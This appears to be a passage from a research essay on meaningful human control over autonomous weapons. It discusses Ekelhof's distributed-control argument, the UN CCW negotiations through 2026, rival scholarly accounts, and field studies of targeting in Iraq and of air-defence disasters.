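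Tracing can fail even in the desert. Suppose the engineer knows that the seeker sometimes mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one, but doesn't know where the force will use the munition. The officer knows the area but has been told only that the munition "hits radars". Neither has all of the necessary understanding, so no one person meets the condition. Training the officer properly would fix this.

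Putting a person at the controls does not guarantee that either condition is met, and people far from the weapon can still meet them. An operator with poor information and ten seconds to decide may do worse on both conditions than a planner who set careful limits the day before.

However, the account is hard to turn into a rule because it does not specify whose reasons count when a minister, a commander and an engineer want different things, or how closely a weapon must follow those reasons. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, which is a weak requirement for an attack involving dozens of people.

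### What several versions take for granted

In the invented case of the truck on the road, the chief of combat operations, the drone crew and the pilot could each have prevented the strike, but none of them settled it alone. The pilot made the last decision and knew least about the target. This case doesn't fit the image of the button, which suggests that an attack has a final decision and that the person who makes it could control the whole attack.

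Many versions also focus on control close to the weapon, because the critical functions and the chance to intervene in time both belong to the last steps of a mission. Ekelhof objects that this focus misses how militaries spread control over the whole targeting process. Dutch government advisers made a related point in 2015 when they wrote of a "wider loop" of human decisions around a weapon. The criticism applies less to Roff and Moyes and to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who also consider earlier stages.

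The least examined assumption is that crewed weapons already meet the standard for meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre deliberately started from how people use weapons today, and warned against a standard so strict that it would rule out many accepted weapons. That is sensible if the aim is a treaty states will sign. But it bases the standard on present practice, which includes pilots who do not know what they are bombing or why. Considered individually, these pilots do not meet Article 36's information condition.

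Article 36 has accepted at least part of this consequence. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), its response to a United Nations draft, it wrote that states must not permit any weapon system "or practice in the use of force" that lacks meaningful human control. A ban on practices could cover even a badly run strike by a crewed aircraft. Article 36 also welcomed a passage extending the draft's description of autonomous weapons to those that need only nominal human input after activation, such as the thoughtless press of a button.

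### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary and blinding laser weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2019 the parties agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and that states should consider this across a weapon's life cycle. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to draft elements of a possible agreement.

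The group's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 version would have prohibited using autonomous weapons without it. By its last week, in September 2026, the group was moving to "control and human judgment". The change in word order mattered to Israel. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said that the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over a working system. Israel wanted judgement exercised through design, mission planning and activation to count as well.

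One proposal would require people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore said this would be difficult in air defence, where incoming missiles may leave a crew only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh, by contrast, feared that a reference to "indirect" control would reduce human involvement to a remote formality.

At this session, the ICRC's delegate argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can do this by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of the operation. The United Nations transcript also shows disagreement about how binding such limits should be. The ICRC called the listed measures a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary.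 Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations.

The group also had to decide when a human choice made in advance is specific enough. Shortly before adoption, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack can determine a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system only a category and it selects the objects to attack, the weapon still falls within the description of an autonomous one (United Nations transcript). One delegation objected to adding the moment of engagement to this test because, in its view, the critical judgement is complete once personnel have determined the specific target (United Nations transcript). Planners can therefore count as the people who chose the target, which weakens the link between control and the operator. But a planner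 who selects a convoy a day before the attack cannot know who will be in it when it is hit.

### Control over a weapon's whole life, or only its use?

The report adopted on 4 September 2026 attaches control mainly to the use of a weapon, but keeps some measures for earlier stages. A week later, In den Bosch summarised it in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. He separately listed measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, which rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

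Earlier drafts had gone further. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) included a provision against states manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing during the final week because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal (United Nations transcript).

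Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but its claims about the text can be checked, and they fit the chair's summary. The deletions matter because an operator can set a time limit on a weapon but cannot make up for poor testing. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written the month before, had called requirements for testing, predictability and reliability essential to making control meaningful.

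The convention's review conference in November did not resolve the matter. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty, a majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November, the parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from an earlier proposal. The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate as reported does not specify where control must lie, so design and development could return to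 the text, though any state can keep them out.

The US directive covers more of a weapon's life. Its January 2023 version applies the standard of appropriate judgement to design and requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can understand. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding. The human judgement still concerns the use of force, and the earlier steps are meant to make that judgement possible. The directive binds only the Pentagon, whose deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

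It also separates autonomous weapons from "semi-autonomous" ones, much as the UN chair does. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, as long as the operator decides which individual targets or specific groups to engage. The duty to allow appropriate judgement applies to these weapons too, but they do not normally need the special senior review. Much of the software that could lead an operator to fire when a computer prompts them therefore gets lighter checks.

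## Ekelhof's argument that control is distributed

Merel Ekelhof argues that meaningful human control should be judged across the whole targeting process. She thinks people who debate it are wrong to focus, as they usually do, on whether the person at the weapon controls it, because in NATO forces many people share the decisions that matter, and most of them have finished their work before the aircraft takes off. She made this case in 2018, in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* and in a post for the ICRC, and again in 2019, in the article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* and in her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War*.

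### How she did the research

Ekelhof consulted more than fifty practitioners from several countries, including targeteers, weaponeers, operators, planners, intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers. Some gave formal interviews and others talked informally. Besides the courses and exercises, she took part in wargames and observed simulations. Few civilians get this close to the work, and her account includes difficulties that doctrine leaves out.

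The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the information in the 2018 article for release. Ekelhof keeps her interviewees' names confidential, although she offers an overview of the command centres and offices she consulted. Outsiders therefore can't check what an unnamed officer told her, or tell whether the defence ministry removed anything before release.

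Ekelhof's examples are mostly American because, she explains, European states could not match American spending on new military technology and she lacked reliable sources on China and Russia. In courses and exercises, staff work without a real enemy, and for real missions she relied heavily on what practitioners told her. Her research is good evidence of how NATO forces organise targeting but weaker evidence of how they behave under pressure. It cannot show that other armed forces spread control in the same way.

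### A night mission against a compound

Her main example, in the ICRC post, is a planned attack that she describes as routine. An F-16 carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates using satellite signals. The target is a military compound, and the pilot has to attack it at night, through cloud and heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot studies a target package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact point to hit, the recommended number and type of weapons, a collateral damage estimate and the weather forecast. The estimated risk to civilians is low, as long as the pilot takes the precautions that planners have already chosen. The mission then goes through the six steps.

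| Step | What the pilot does | What the pilot relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound | Coordinates already in the aircraft's system |
| Fix | Typically does not confirm the target by eye, because of the weather | The staff's approval of the target before take-off, and the guidance systems |
| Track | Keeps flying, since the compound does not move | The same approval |
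| Target | Loads the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact, if the crew has not done so before take-off | Vetting, validation and legal advice by other people |
| Engage | Presses the release switch, which aircrews call "pickling" | A computer that suggests the moment, and the bomb's own steering |
| Assess | Reports the strike, as far as the weather allows | Later surveillance to establish the damage |

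The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point in these steps. Ekelhof concludes that the pilot's confidence that the attack is lawful rests largely on trust in superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance.

The pilot decides only how to fly the aircraft into position and whether to press the switch on the computer's cue. The pilot could refuse, but would have little information for catching a mistake. If a family had taken shelter in the compound that afternoon, the pilot would not be able to tell from the cockpit.

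Ekelhof chose conditions that suit her argument. On a clear night, with a bomb the crew guides by laser, somebody in the aircraft would probably be watching the target. She took most of the details from interviews, because little has been published about what aircrews do at this stage. She gives no figure for how many missions resemble this one, but her argument depends only on armed forces flying such missions routinely.

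### Why she calls it the wrong question

Her reasoning runs as follows.

1. People who discuss meaningful human control mostly examine the relationship between operator and weapon at the time of use.
2. They assume that the operators of crewed weapons already exercise such control.
3. The F-16 pilot neither sees the target nor assesses whether the attack is lawful.
4. Other people made the critical choices earlier, when they set objectives, approved the compound, estimated the harm, selected the bomb and imposed restrictions.
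5. Asking whether the operator controls the weapon may therefore be the wrong question. It would be better to ask how the military organisation can, or cannot, ensure meaningful human control over critical targeting decisions.

Ekelhof sees a case for either answer to the question of whether the operator exercises control. The pilot resembles Article 36's person at the fire button. But if the briefing was adequate, the pilot presses the switch to produce a known effect on a known target. She does not choose between the two answers because both leave out everyone who worked on the attack before the pilot.

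Ekelhof calls her alternative distributed control, which is "spread across a range of individuals (and sometimes technologies)" who work in different phases of targeting. She argues that there is usually no ultimate decision like pulling a trigger, and that many critical decisions have no direct causal link to the use of a weapon. For instance, staff may approve a target before they have considered how to attack it.

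This leads Ekelhof to dispute the ICRC's idea of a weapon's "critical functions". Her 2018 article argues that staff select targets over several phases, so selection is part of the targeting process rather than a function of the weapon. She wants diplomats to discuss "autonomous targeting" instead of autonomous weapons, which would extend the discussion to intelligence software that doesn't fire weapons. She compares the present focus on weapons to assembling a jigsaw puzzle while looking at one corner of it through a straw.

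In the ICRC post, Ekelhof allows that the concept of meaningful human control could still mark the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, as long as people apply it with the distribution of control in mind. She also warns that a treaty or declaration based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. A rule that every operator must personally verify the target, for example, would forbid the F-16 mission without improving the work that went into choosing the compound.

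Ekelhof's argument has some support from outside the debate on autonomous weapons. She cites a 2014 study of American drone strikes by Larry Lewis for the research organisation CNA. Drones ought to help protect civilians, partly because they can watch a target for a long time. Lewis nevertheless found that civilians faced a greater risk when forces neglected factors in the targeting process other than the aircraft. Reducing casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training. Those drones had human crews, so the finding does not settle anything about autonomous weapons, but it does show that a force can use a suitable weapon and still endanger civilians through failures elsewhere in the process.

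### Roorda and the Dutch "wider loop"

Mark Roorda had made part of this argument in 2015. He argues that no rule of the law of armed conflict requires a weapon to tell a soldier from a civilian or to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, two things critics often say a machine cannot do. The law governs the effects of human decisions to attack, so a commander who understands what a weapon cannot do may still use it lawfully in a place where that weakness does no harm. He concludes that forces could lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and if humans keep making the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon in the conditions at the time.

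Roorda argues that all the planning culminates in "one essential decision", which a human makes and for which humans are therefore responsible. Ekelhof doubts that there is normally such a decision. Roorda's account makes it easier to say who was in control, but Ekelhof's fits the F-16 mission better, because the pilot who releases the bomb has not chosen the target and the commander who approved the target does not choose when to release the bomb. *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, a University of Amsterdam thesis, examined how field commanders can use existing targeting frameworks to keep control of autonomous weapons, a question close to Roorda's.

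The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach also puts control before the launch. According to *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), commanders exercise meaningful human control under this approach when they plan the attack. Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a professor of the philosophy of science and technology, wrote the report for ICRAC, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots.

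Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Roorda and Ekelhof alongside the Dutch approach, which is only partly fair to Ekelhof. Roorda argues that careful planning can make the use of an autonomous weapon lawful, and the Dutch approach treats planning as sufficient control. Ekelhof proposes a way of examining control, and says that careless use of autonomous technology could lead to an unacceptable loss of it. Still, her conclusion fits the policy of the government whose ministries commissioned her work, which is a reason to test her argument closely but not evidence against it.

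### The case for looking at the last moment

Ekelhof describes the debate fairly with regard to the ICRC's critical functions, but less fairly with regard to Article 36, which included attack planners in its conditions from the start. Other participants focus on the operator deliberately. Estonia and Finland argued in 2018 that the most critical point is the final interaction between a human and a weapon before it delivers force, and Amoroso and Tamburrini agree. Circumstances change quickly in war, and the last person to act has the last chance to notice a change.

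The F-16 mission shows that the last person to act may know the least. Giving this pilot more authority without more information would protect nobody. People who value human control at the last moment can accept this and still argue that somebody, whether the pilot or an analyst using another sensor, should have a current view of the compound and the power to stop the attack. If the weather prevents this, a commander has to judge whether the earlier checks are recent enough. Ekelhof's approach helps to identify who could do these things, but it gives no reason to think a late check matters less than an early one.

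### When accepted practice falls short

If the pilot does not meet the standard of meaningful human control, Ekelhof infers that the standard focuses on the wrong person, but one could equally infer that the mission isn't good enough. Part of her case for studying distributed control is that it has "shaped operations over the past decades" and remains standard practice. That is a good reason for diplomats to understand the practice, but it does not show that the practice is acceptable.

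E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* is more suspicious of current practice. It examines how new technology increasingly compromises human control, looking at existing weapons such as South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun and Israel's Harpy loitering munition. If control has been eroding for decades, present missions are a poor standard for judging future ones.

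Ekelhof is aware that describing a practice is different from defending it. In a note to the 2018 article, she distinguishes the human-machine relationship that would best achieve a goal from the one people would consider ethically acceptable. She also concedes that such a complex process is prone to human error. She wants to keep a threshold for human control, but she does not specify which decisions a person must always make or how many imperfect checks add up to enough control. Two governments could therefore accept her whole description of targeting and still disagree about whether to permit a particular weapon.

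### Coordinates and categories

The F-16 mission and an attack by an autonomous weapon differ in how the specific target is chosen, which matters for her argument. The F-16's bomb steers itself to coordinates that a person chose. Analysts studied that compound, a board validated it and a commander approved it. If a force sends an autonomous weapon to look for armoured vehicles in a valley, people have approved a category and a place, but nobody has vetted the particular vehicle it hits, because the weapon's sensors and software select that vehicle after launch. The early phases of targeting may look the same on paper in both cases, but they settle much less about what the autonomous weapon will hit.

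Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), illustrate the difference with guided missiles. A crew may fire a salvo at a specific line of enemy tanks that people have already identified, and the missiles may then coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini still count this as full human control, because humans chose that line of tanks. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches a "kill box", an area marked out by the operator, and strikes a target it finds there. The operator has to believe that the box contains a valid target, since the missile cannot circle and wait. Even so, they see a missing link between the human decision and the object hit.

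They add that an earlier Brimstone, which worked only in its autonomous mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. A major user of the weapon therefore wanted a human to choose the particular target in that campaign, though it might not insist on this against a column of tanks in open country.

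Ekelhof can reply that her approach reveals the problem, because examining the process phase by phase shows that the choice of a particular vehicle has moved from people to software. But she defines control as sometimes spread across technologies as well as individuals. If the software's share counts as control in the same sense as a commander's, then moving a decision to software redistributes control without reducing it. Her warnings about losing human control suggest that she would reject this reading, but a usable standard would have to exclude it explicitly.

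### A scale of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the wider loop mainly because it permits too much. They argue that a state owes a duty of care to civilians, and that it loses the means of meeting that duty if nobody can influence a weapon after launch. They mention a newer version of Harpy that can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. A plan that was sound at take-off may be badly out of date by then. They report that the ICRC made a similar objection in 2019, saying that the wider loop did not adequately capture the human control that the law requires.

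They also reject a ban on every form of autonomy, which would catch defences such as Iron Dome that few people find objectionable when they shoot down incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead give human control three jobs. It must stop a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians, preserve the conditions for holding someone criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions over people's lives. They then adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

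- Level 1: a person selects the targets and starts any attack.
- Level 2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- Level 3: a program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- Level 4: a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
- Level 5: a program selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set at planning or activation, and no person takes any further part.

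Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States may agree on exceptions, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would write as "if-then" rules about what the weapon is for, where the force will use it and how it works. A purely defensive system that shoots at objects in a predictable setting could operate at level 4. Level 3 could be enough for planned targets, because people have already chosen them and the operator needs only to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. A weapon's ability to circle for long periods, learn or swarm counts in favour of stricter control. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a human.

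Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale gives a clearer answer than Ekelhof's account, but the F-16 mission shows a weakness in the scale. The mission belongs at level 1 because people chose the compound and a pilot started the attack. Yet the pilot cannot confirm that nothing has changed at the compound, which Amoroso and Tamburrini ask of an operator at level 3. Their scale ranks attacks by who picks the target, and a person can pick a target using outdated information. They also require training and adequate information for operators, but they wrote these requirements with autonomous systems in mind. Ekelhof's question about what each participant knows would be a useful addition to the scale.

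### Limits set in advance

Nathan Wood (2026), of the Hamburg University of Technology, defends control exercised before launch more directly than Ekelhof does. Writing in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, he considers weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. Some accounts of meaningful human control require a person to supervise the weapon throughout, and he calls such accounts bans in disguise. In his view, the people who deploy a weapon can control it by limiting its targets and the conditions of its use, and by tying each deployment to a distinct human decision. He contrasts weapons that work within such limits, which he says extend their user's will, with "will-offloading" systems.

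Wood gives the example of an office thermostat that he can set only in the morning. A colleague with a medical condition is due to visit and will fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat has no information about the colleague and lowers the temperature. Wood argues that the thermostat was under his control all along, and that he failed in his duty by forgetting his colleague when he set it. This directly challenges Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons.

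In this example, control is easier to achieve but also less reassuring. A commander might have full control, in Wood's sense, of a munition sent over a busy port for a day and still be wrong to send it. Civilians' safety depends on how carefully the commander set the limits. Wood also assumes that the states and companies involved act in good faith and try to obey the law. His disagreement with Amoroso and Tamburrini is narrower than it first appears, because they too accept very tight limits in place of later supervision, though only as a rare exception. Wood treats well-chosen limits as a normal way to exercise control.

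Wood and Ekelhof both look for control before the launch. Wood focuses on the relationship between people and what a machine does, and says that it matters less which people are involved, but Ekelhof treats this as the main issue. If a minister sets the permitted target types, a planner draws the area and a commander fixes the duration, it isn't obvious whose will the weapon extends.

### Control that nobody holds

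If everyone shares control, perhaps no one has enough to prevent a mistake. In the F-16 mission, the validation board may approve a target without knowing which weapon will hit it. The weaponeer selects a bomb for a target others have vouched for, and the pilot relies on both the board and the weaponeer. If the compound has become a shelter for refugees, each of them can truthfully say that someone else should have noticed. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect people in the chain to defend themselves against criminal charges by citing their limited roles.

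Ekelhof acknowledges that each decision affects or limits what people later in the chain can control, and that autonomous technologies could leave a lack of accountability if forces introduce them without thinking through the effects. She also sees an advantage in spreading decisions, since it provides several opportunities to apply checks and balances. These checks are a strong safeguard when each person has the information, time and authority to object. They provide little protection if each person assumes that the previous one checked, and an organisation chart would not show whether this is happening.

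The number of people involved is a poor measure of control. Ekelhof cites an estimate by the researcher Merel Noorman that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. The figure supports her point that removing the pilot from the cockpit changes the work people do but does not eliminate it. But it includes mechanics and take-off and landing crews, most of whom have no say in what the drone attacks.

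NATO doctrine answers part of the objection by assigning a commander to approve each planned target, so someone is always formally in charge. That commander still depends on what the staff report. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would add a modest requirement that at least one person understands the system and can expect to answer for the outcome. Ekelhof's account would be stronger if it included a similar requirement for every critical decision, along with a named person able to refuse.

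Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, focuses on oversight. This shift is helpful because someone can oversee a process without taking part in it. After a strike, an inspector who had no control over it can compare the target package with the video to find out whether the people who did have control used it. The idea of distributed control allows for such an inspector but does not require one.

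*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, also describes practices spread over many locations and networked systems. It treats "distributed agency" as a source of basic operational, ethical and legal difficulties that are more than straightforward problems to solve. Ekelhof looks for control across the distributed process, whereas the brief suggests that distribution may be part of what makes control hard to keep.

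### Does the argument carry over to dynamic targeting?

Ekelhof's 2018 article is mainly about deliberate targeting, but she says in a note that it applies "in large part" to dynamic targeting too. She adds that autonomous technologies raise distinct issues in dynamic targeting, which she leaves for a possible later piece. The ICRC post goes a little further with the claim that control is also distributed in dynamic missions, although the pilot's part in ensuring that the attack is lawful may be very different.

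The argument carries over to dynamic targeting when the crews are human, as the invented case of the truck on the road shows. But the people in that case were less independent of each other than in a planned attack, because there was no second team to vet the identification weeks later. Accounts of Talon Anvil, the American strike cell that overrode drone crews' doubts, suggest that taking part in the process may then give people little control over it.

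The difference is greater with autonomous weapons. Roorda explains that in dynamic targeting, the early phases may have approved only a set of targets, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the people on duty must do the rest when a vehicle appears. An autonomous weapon would take over that work. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore find the wider loop largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, though they grant it some value for planned attacks on known targets.

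A drone crew that finds a truck can wait for the target engagement authority to approve the attack. If a weapon finds the truck on its own and attacks without reporting back, the authority can have approved only the launch, perhaps hours earlier and without knowing there would be a truck. Supporters of setting limits in advance would have to show that the limits on area, duration and targets were tight enough for that one approval to cover whatever the weapon found.

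## What field studies show about judgement in targeting

Dividing the work of targeting can add checks, or it can leave everybody relying on somebody else to catch a mistake. Researchers other than Ekelhof have studied how people in the targeting chain use their judgement, and their work helps show when each happens. Because armed forces keep real attacks secret, little of this work comes from watching them. Most of the researchers interviewed people or used accounts written afterwards.

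Someone with a formal role in an attack, such as reviewing the target or releasing the bomb, may lack the information to judge whether it should go ahead, or the power to stop it. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot had the power to refuse but little information, while the drone crew over Karama had live video but could not make Talon Anvil wait. For a check to work, one person needs the role, the information and the power, or the people who have them need to talk to each other in time.

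### Aircrews and headquarters staff in Iraq, 2003

In *A choking(?) engine of war*, Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022) argue that individuals still shape targeting. They disagree with Astrid Nordin and Dan Öberg, who argue that targeting has become an endless processing of targets, in which the process itself acts and people have little left to judge. Danielsson and Ljungkvist chose the 2003 invasion of Iraq because it looks like a hard case for their view. The coalition had new technology, a new targeting doctrine, detailed handbooks and many lawyers, and it sometimes destroyed a confirmed target within twelve minutes. If individuals still shaped targeting there, they probably do so in less regulated campaigns too.

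Their material is second-hand, largely "lessons learned" reports by armed forces, think tanks and individual scholars. They read these reports for what people did when the manuals did not fit the situation. They treat targeting as a "practice", the philosopher Theodore Schatzki's term for a set of actions held together by shared skills, explicit rules, accepted aims and wider beliefs. People can keep a practice running smoothly, or they can set its parts against each other, for instance by breaking a rule to meet a deadline.

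Some of the improvisation was harmless. The staff who matched aircraft to fixed targets had planned to work a 12-hour shift, but began working around the clock when they could not keep up with the campaign. Other improvisation removed a legal check. With hundreds of sorties a day, crews attacked some dynamic targets without legal review, especially when ground troops needed close air support. A senior legal adviser at the air operations centre said nobody would normally wake him at night for such a target. Staff also fell behind in assessing results. They began to rely on mission reports and the weapons used to assume which targets crews had hit, and crews sometimes attacked a target again unnecessarily.

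Elsewhere, roles overlapped. The rules of engagement required "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military one, but did not specify whether the troops or the pilot had the final say when ground troops called in an aircraft. Army and air force lawyers interpreted the rule differently. This illustrates the danger of divided work, because each side could believe that the other was responsible for identifying the target.

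Many aircrews also saw returning with no bombs left as a measure of success, although under the campaign's doctrine they were supposed to think about the effect of each attack. Some "went shopping" for missions, moving from one ground controller to another, and some pressed controllers for "dump targets" such as abandoned vehicles.

The best evidence that dividing judgement can act as a safeguard comes from the Australians. Their force reviewed every target the Americans proposed and refused to take part when a target did not fit its own understanding of the operation's aims. On about forty missions, Australian pilots declined to drop their bombs, often because of the risk to civilians. One squadron leader said that each pilot had made that decision between one and half a dozen times. Australian commanding officers sometimes prompted these refusals. The pilots therefore had a second assessment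 of the target from people outside the American chain, and superiors who might support a refusal. This put them in a stronger position than a pilot who depends on one headquarters for targets, intelligence and promotion.

Danielsson and Ljungkvist show that people had room to act, but not how often they used it well. They chose examples to illustrate types of behaviour, and the figure of forty refusals comes from a 2004 newspaper report. The lessons-learned reports simplify events, and the American military considered the campaign a great success. Their central concept, human agency, covers both the pilot who refuses to bomb and the pilot who begs for a derelict truck to bomb, so evidence of agency in the chain is not necessarily evidence of careful judgement.

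### Military lawyers

Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, spent much of a decade studying the lawyers who advise on air attacks. He interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and others with targeting experience, focusing on the American and Israeli armed forces, according to his article for the Lieber Institute, *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*. His book on the subject is *The War Lawyers*.

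According to PRIO's *Book Review*, Jones finds that law and war shape each other, contrary to the common view that law stands apart from war and prevents its worst excesses. He also finds that legal work helps to channel violence, including in the selection of targets. In Danielsson and Ljungkvist's summary of Jones's book, lawyers help to produce targets and make attacks legitimate, and they shape the law by interpreting it.

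*In good faith* (Jones, 2021) describes the lawyer's job as to "operationalize" the law, or turn general rules into advice a commander can use. This can make attacks easier to approve. In an invented case, a commander wants to bomb a workshop beside a row of houses. The lawyer could advise against it, but instead suggests a smaller bomb, an attack at night when the street is empty, and another check of who is inside. The commander accepts all three suggestions and approves the attack. The advice makes the residents safer than they would have been under the original plan, but it also gives a lawyer's support to an attack the commander might otherwise have abandoned.

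The adviser in this case has a role and probably good information, but the commander makes the decision. The adviser also answers only the limited question of whether the attack is lawful. Jones (2021) writes that the law may set what violence is allowed for a time, but does not always help people tell right from wrong. If others in the chain hear "lawful" and stop asking whether the attack is necessary or wise, the lawyer's presence could weaken their judgement even though the legal advice was correct.

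Jones's interviews are good evidence of how lawyers and commanders understand their work. They can't establish how many attacks a lawyer stopped or changed, and people who give or rely on legal advice have reasons to present it favourably. Testing the effect of legal advice would require comparing similar attacks with and without legal review. The unreviewed close-support strikes in Iraq might allow this comparison, but accounts of them don't include their effect on civilians. Jones also notes that lawyers' involvement varies by operation and place, so a finding about a large American headquarters may not apply to a small strike cell.

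### Starting from the harm to civilians

Larry Lewis's research for CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses, starts from the harm attacks caused. His 2014 study of drone strikes, which Ekelhof cites, linked civilian risk to the whole targeting process. This is a reason to doubt that a careful operator at the end of that process can make up for poor preparation.

A finding about the whole process does not show who could have prevented a particular death. Two forces might have equally poor casualty records, one because analysts missed a family in the building and the other because commanders ignored analysts who had seen the family. The first force needs better information, whereas the second needs to give its analysts more power to object. A researcher would need records of who knew what, as well as casualty figures, to distinguish the two cases. The Iraq accounts suggest that such records may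 be poorest when they are most needed, since assessing results was among the tasks that suffered when the pace increased.

### Air-defence crews

Ekelhof left air-defence systems out of her analysis, and Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the wider debate has neglected them too. At least 89 armed forces use them. Many of these systems have had automated features for decades, so they offer a record of what happens to a crew's judgement when machines take over parts of the work.

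Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of automated and autonomous features in 28 systems. They then analysed four systems involved in disastrous failures. One was the American Patriot, which has shot down friendly aircraft. The other three had brought down airliners:

- On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people.
- On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people.
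- On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing 176 people.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over these systems has, in some situations, become "effectively meaningless", in two senses. When a decision has to be made, crews cannot deliberate because the system is too fast, its tasks are too complex and the demands on them are too great. Over the years, crews have also had less to control as designers have handed more tasks to the machine. They have moved from active control to passive supervision, and must step in just when the situation is hardest to understand. Bode and Watts think this arrangement unintentionally sets crews up to fail. They add that states have come to accept this reduced role as normal without ever saying so, while their diplomats negotiate over what human control should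 mean.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control at the point of use. The crew must understand how the system identifies and selects targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the surrounding situation, and must be able to scrutinise the system's output instead of trusting it too much. The crew should also be able to abort an attack. Scrutiny takes time, however, and even a crew member with a complete radar picture and an abort button may have only seconds to decide whether to use it.

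On the *Vincennes*, correct information about an airliner was available but did not inform the decision to shoot it down. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain had the power to hold fire, but believed he was facing an attacking fighter. People made this decision, and the error arose in how they read the system's correct altitude data under stress and passed it on. This fits Bode and Watts's emphasis on the interaction between crew and system.

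Bode and Watts have weaker evidence on how common such failures are. They examined disasters and did not compare them with occasions when a crew noticed an airliner and held fire. Three airliners shot down over 32 years, by different weapons and forces, do not establish a trend. Fear also contributed to these events. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Iran was expecting American retaliation when an Iranian crew fired in 2020. Bode and Watts worked with the campaign group Drone Wars UK and support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their catalogue is public, though, so others can check its entries.

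Unlike most targeting, air defence also leaves very little time for anyone outside the crew to take part, and no validation board meets while a missile is approaching. The study shows how little a crew may contribute when the earlier stages have not prepared it for an unfamiliar case. It does not show that the longer process behind a planned attack fails in the same way.

### Recent interviews on software in targeting

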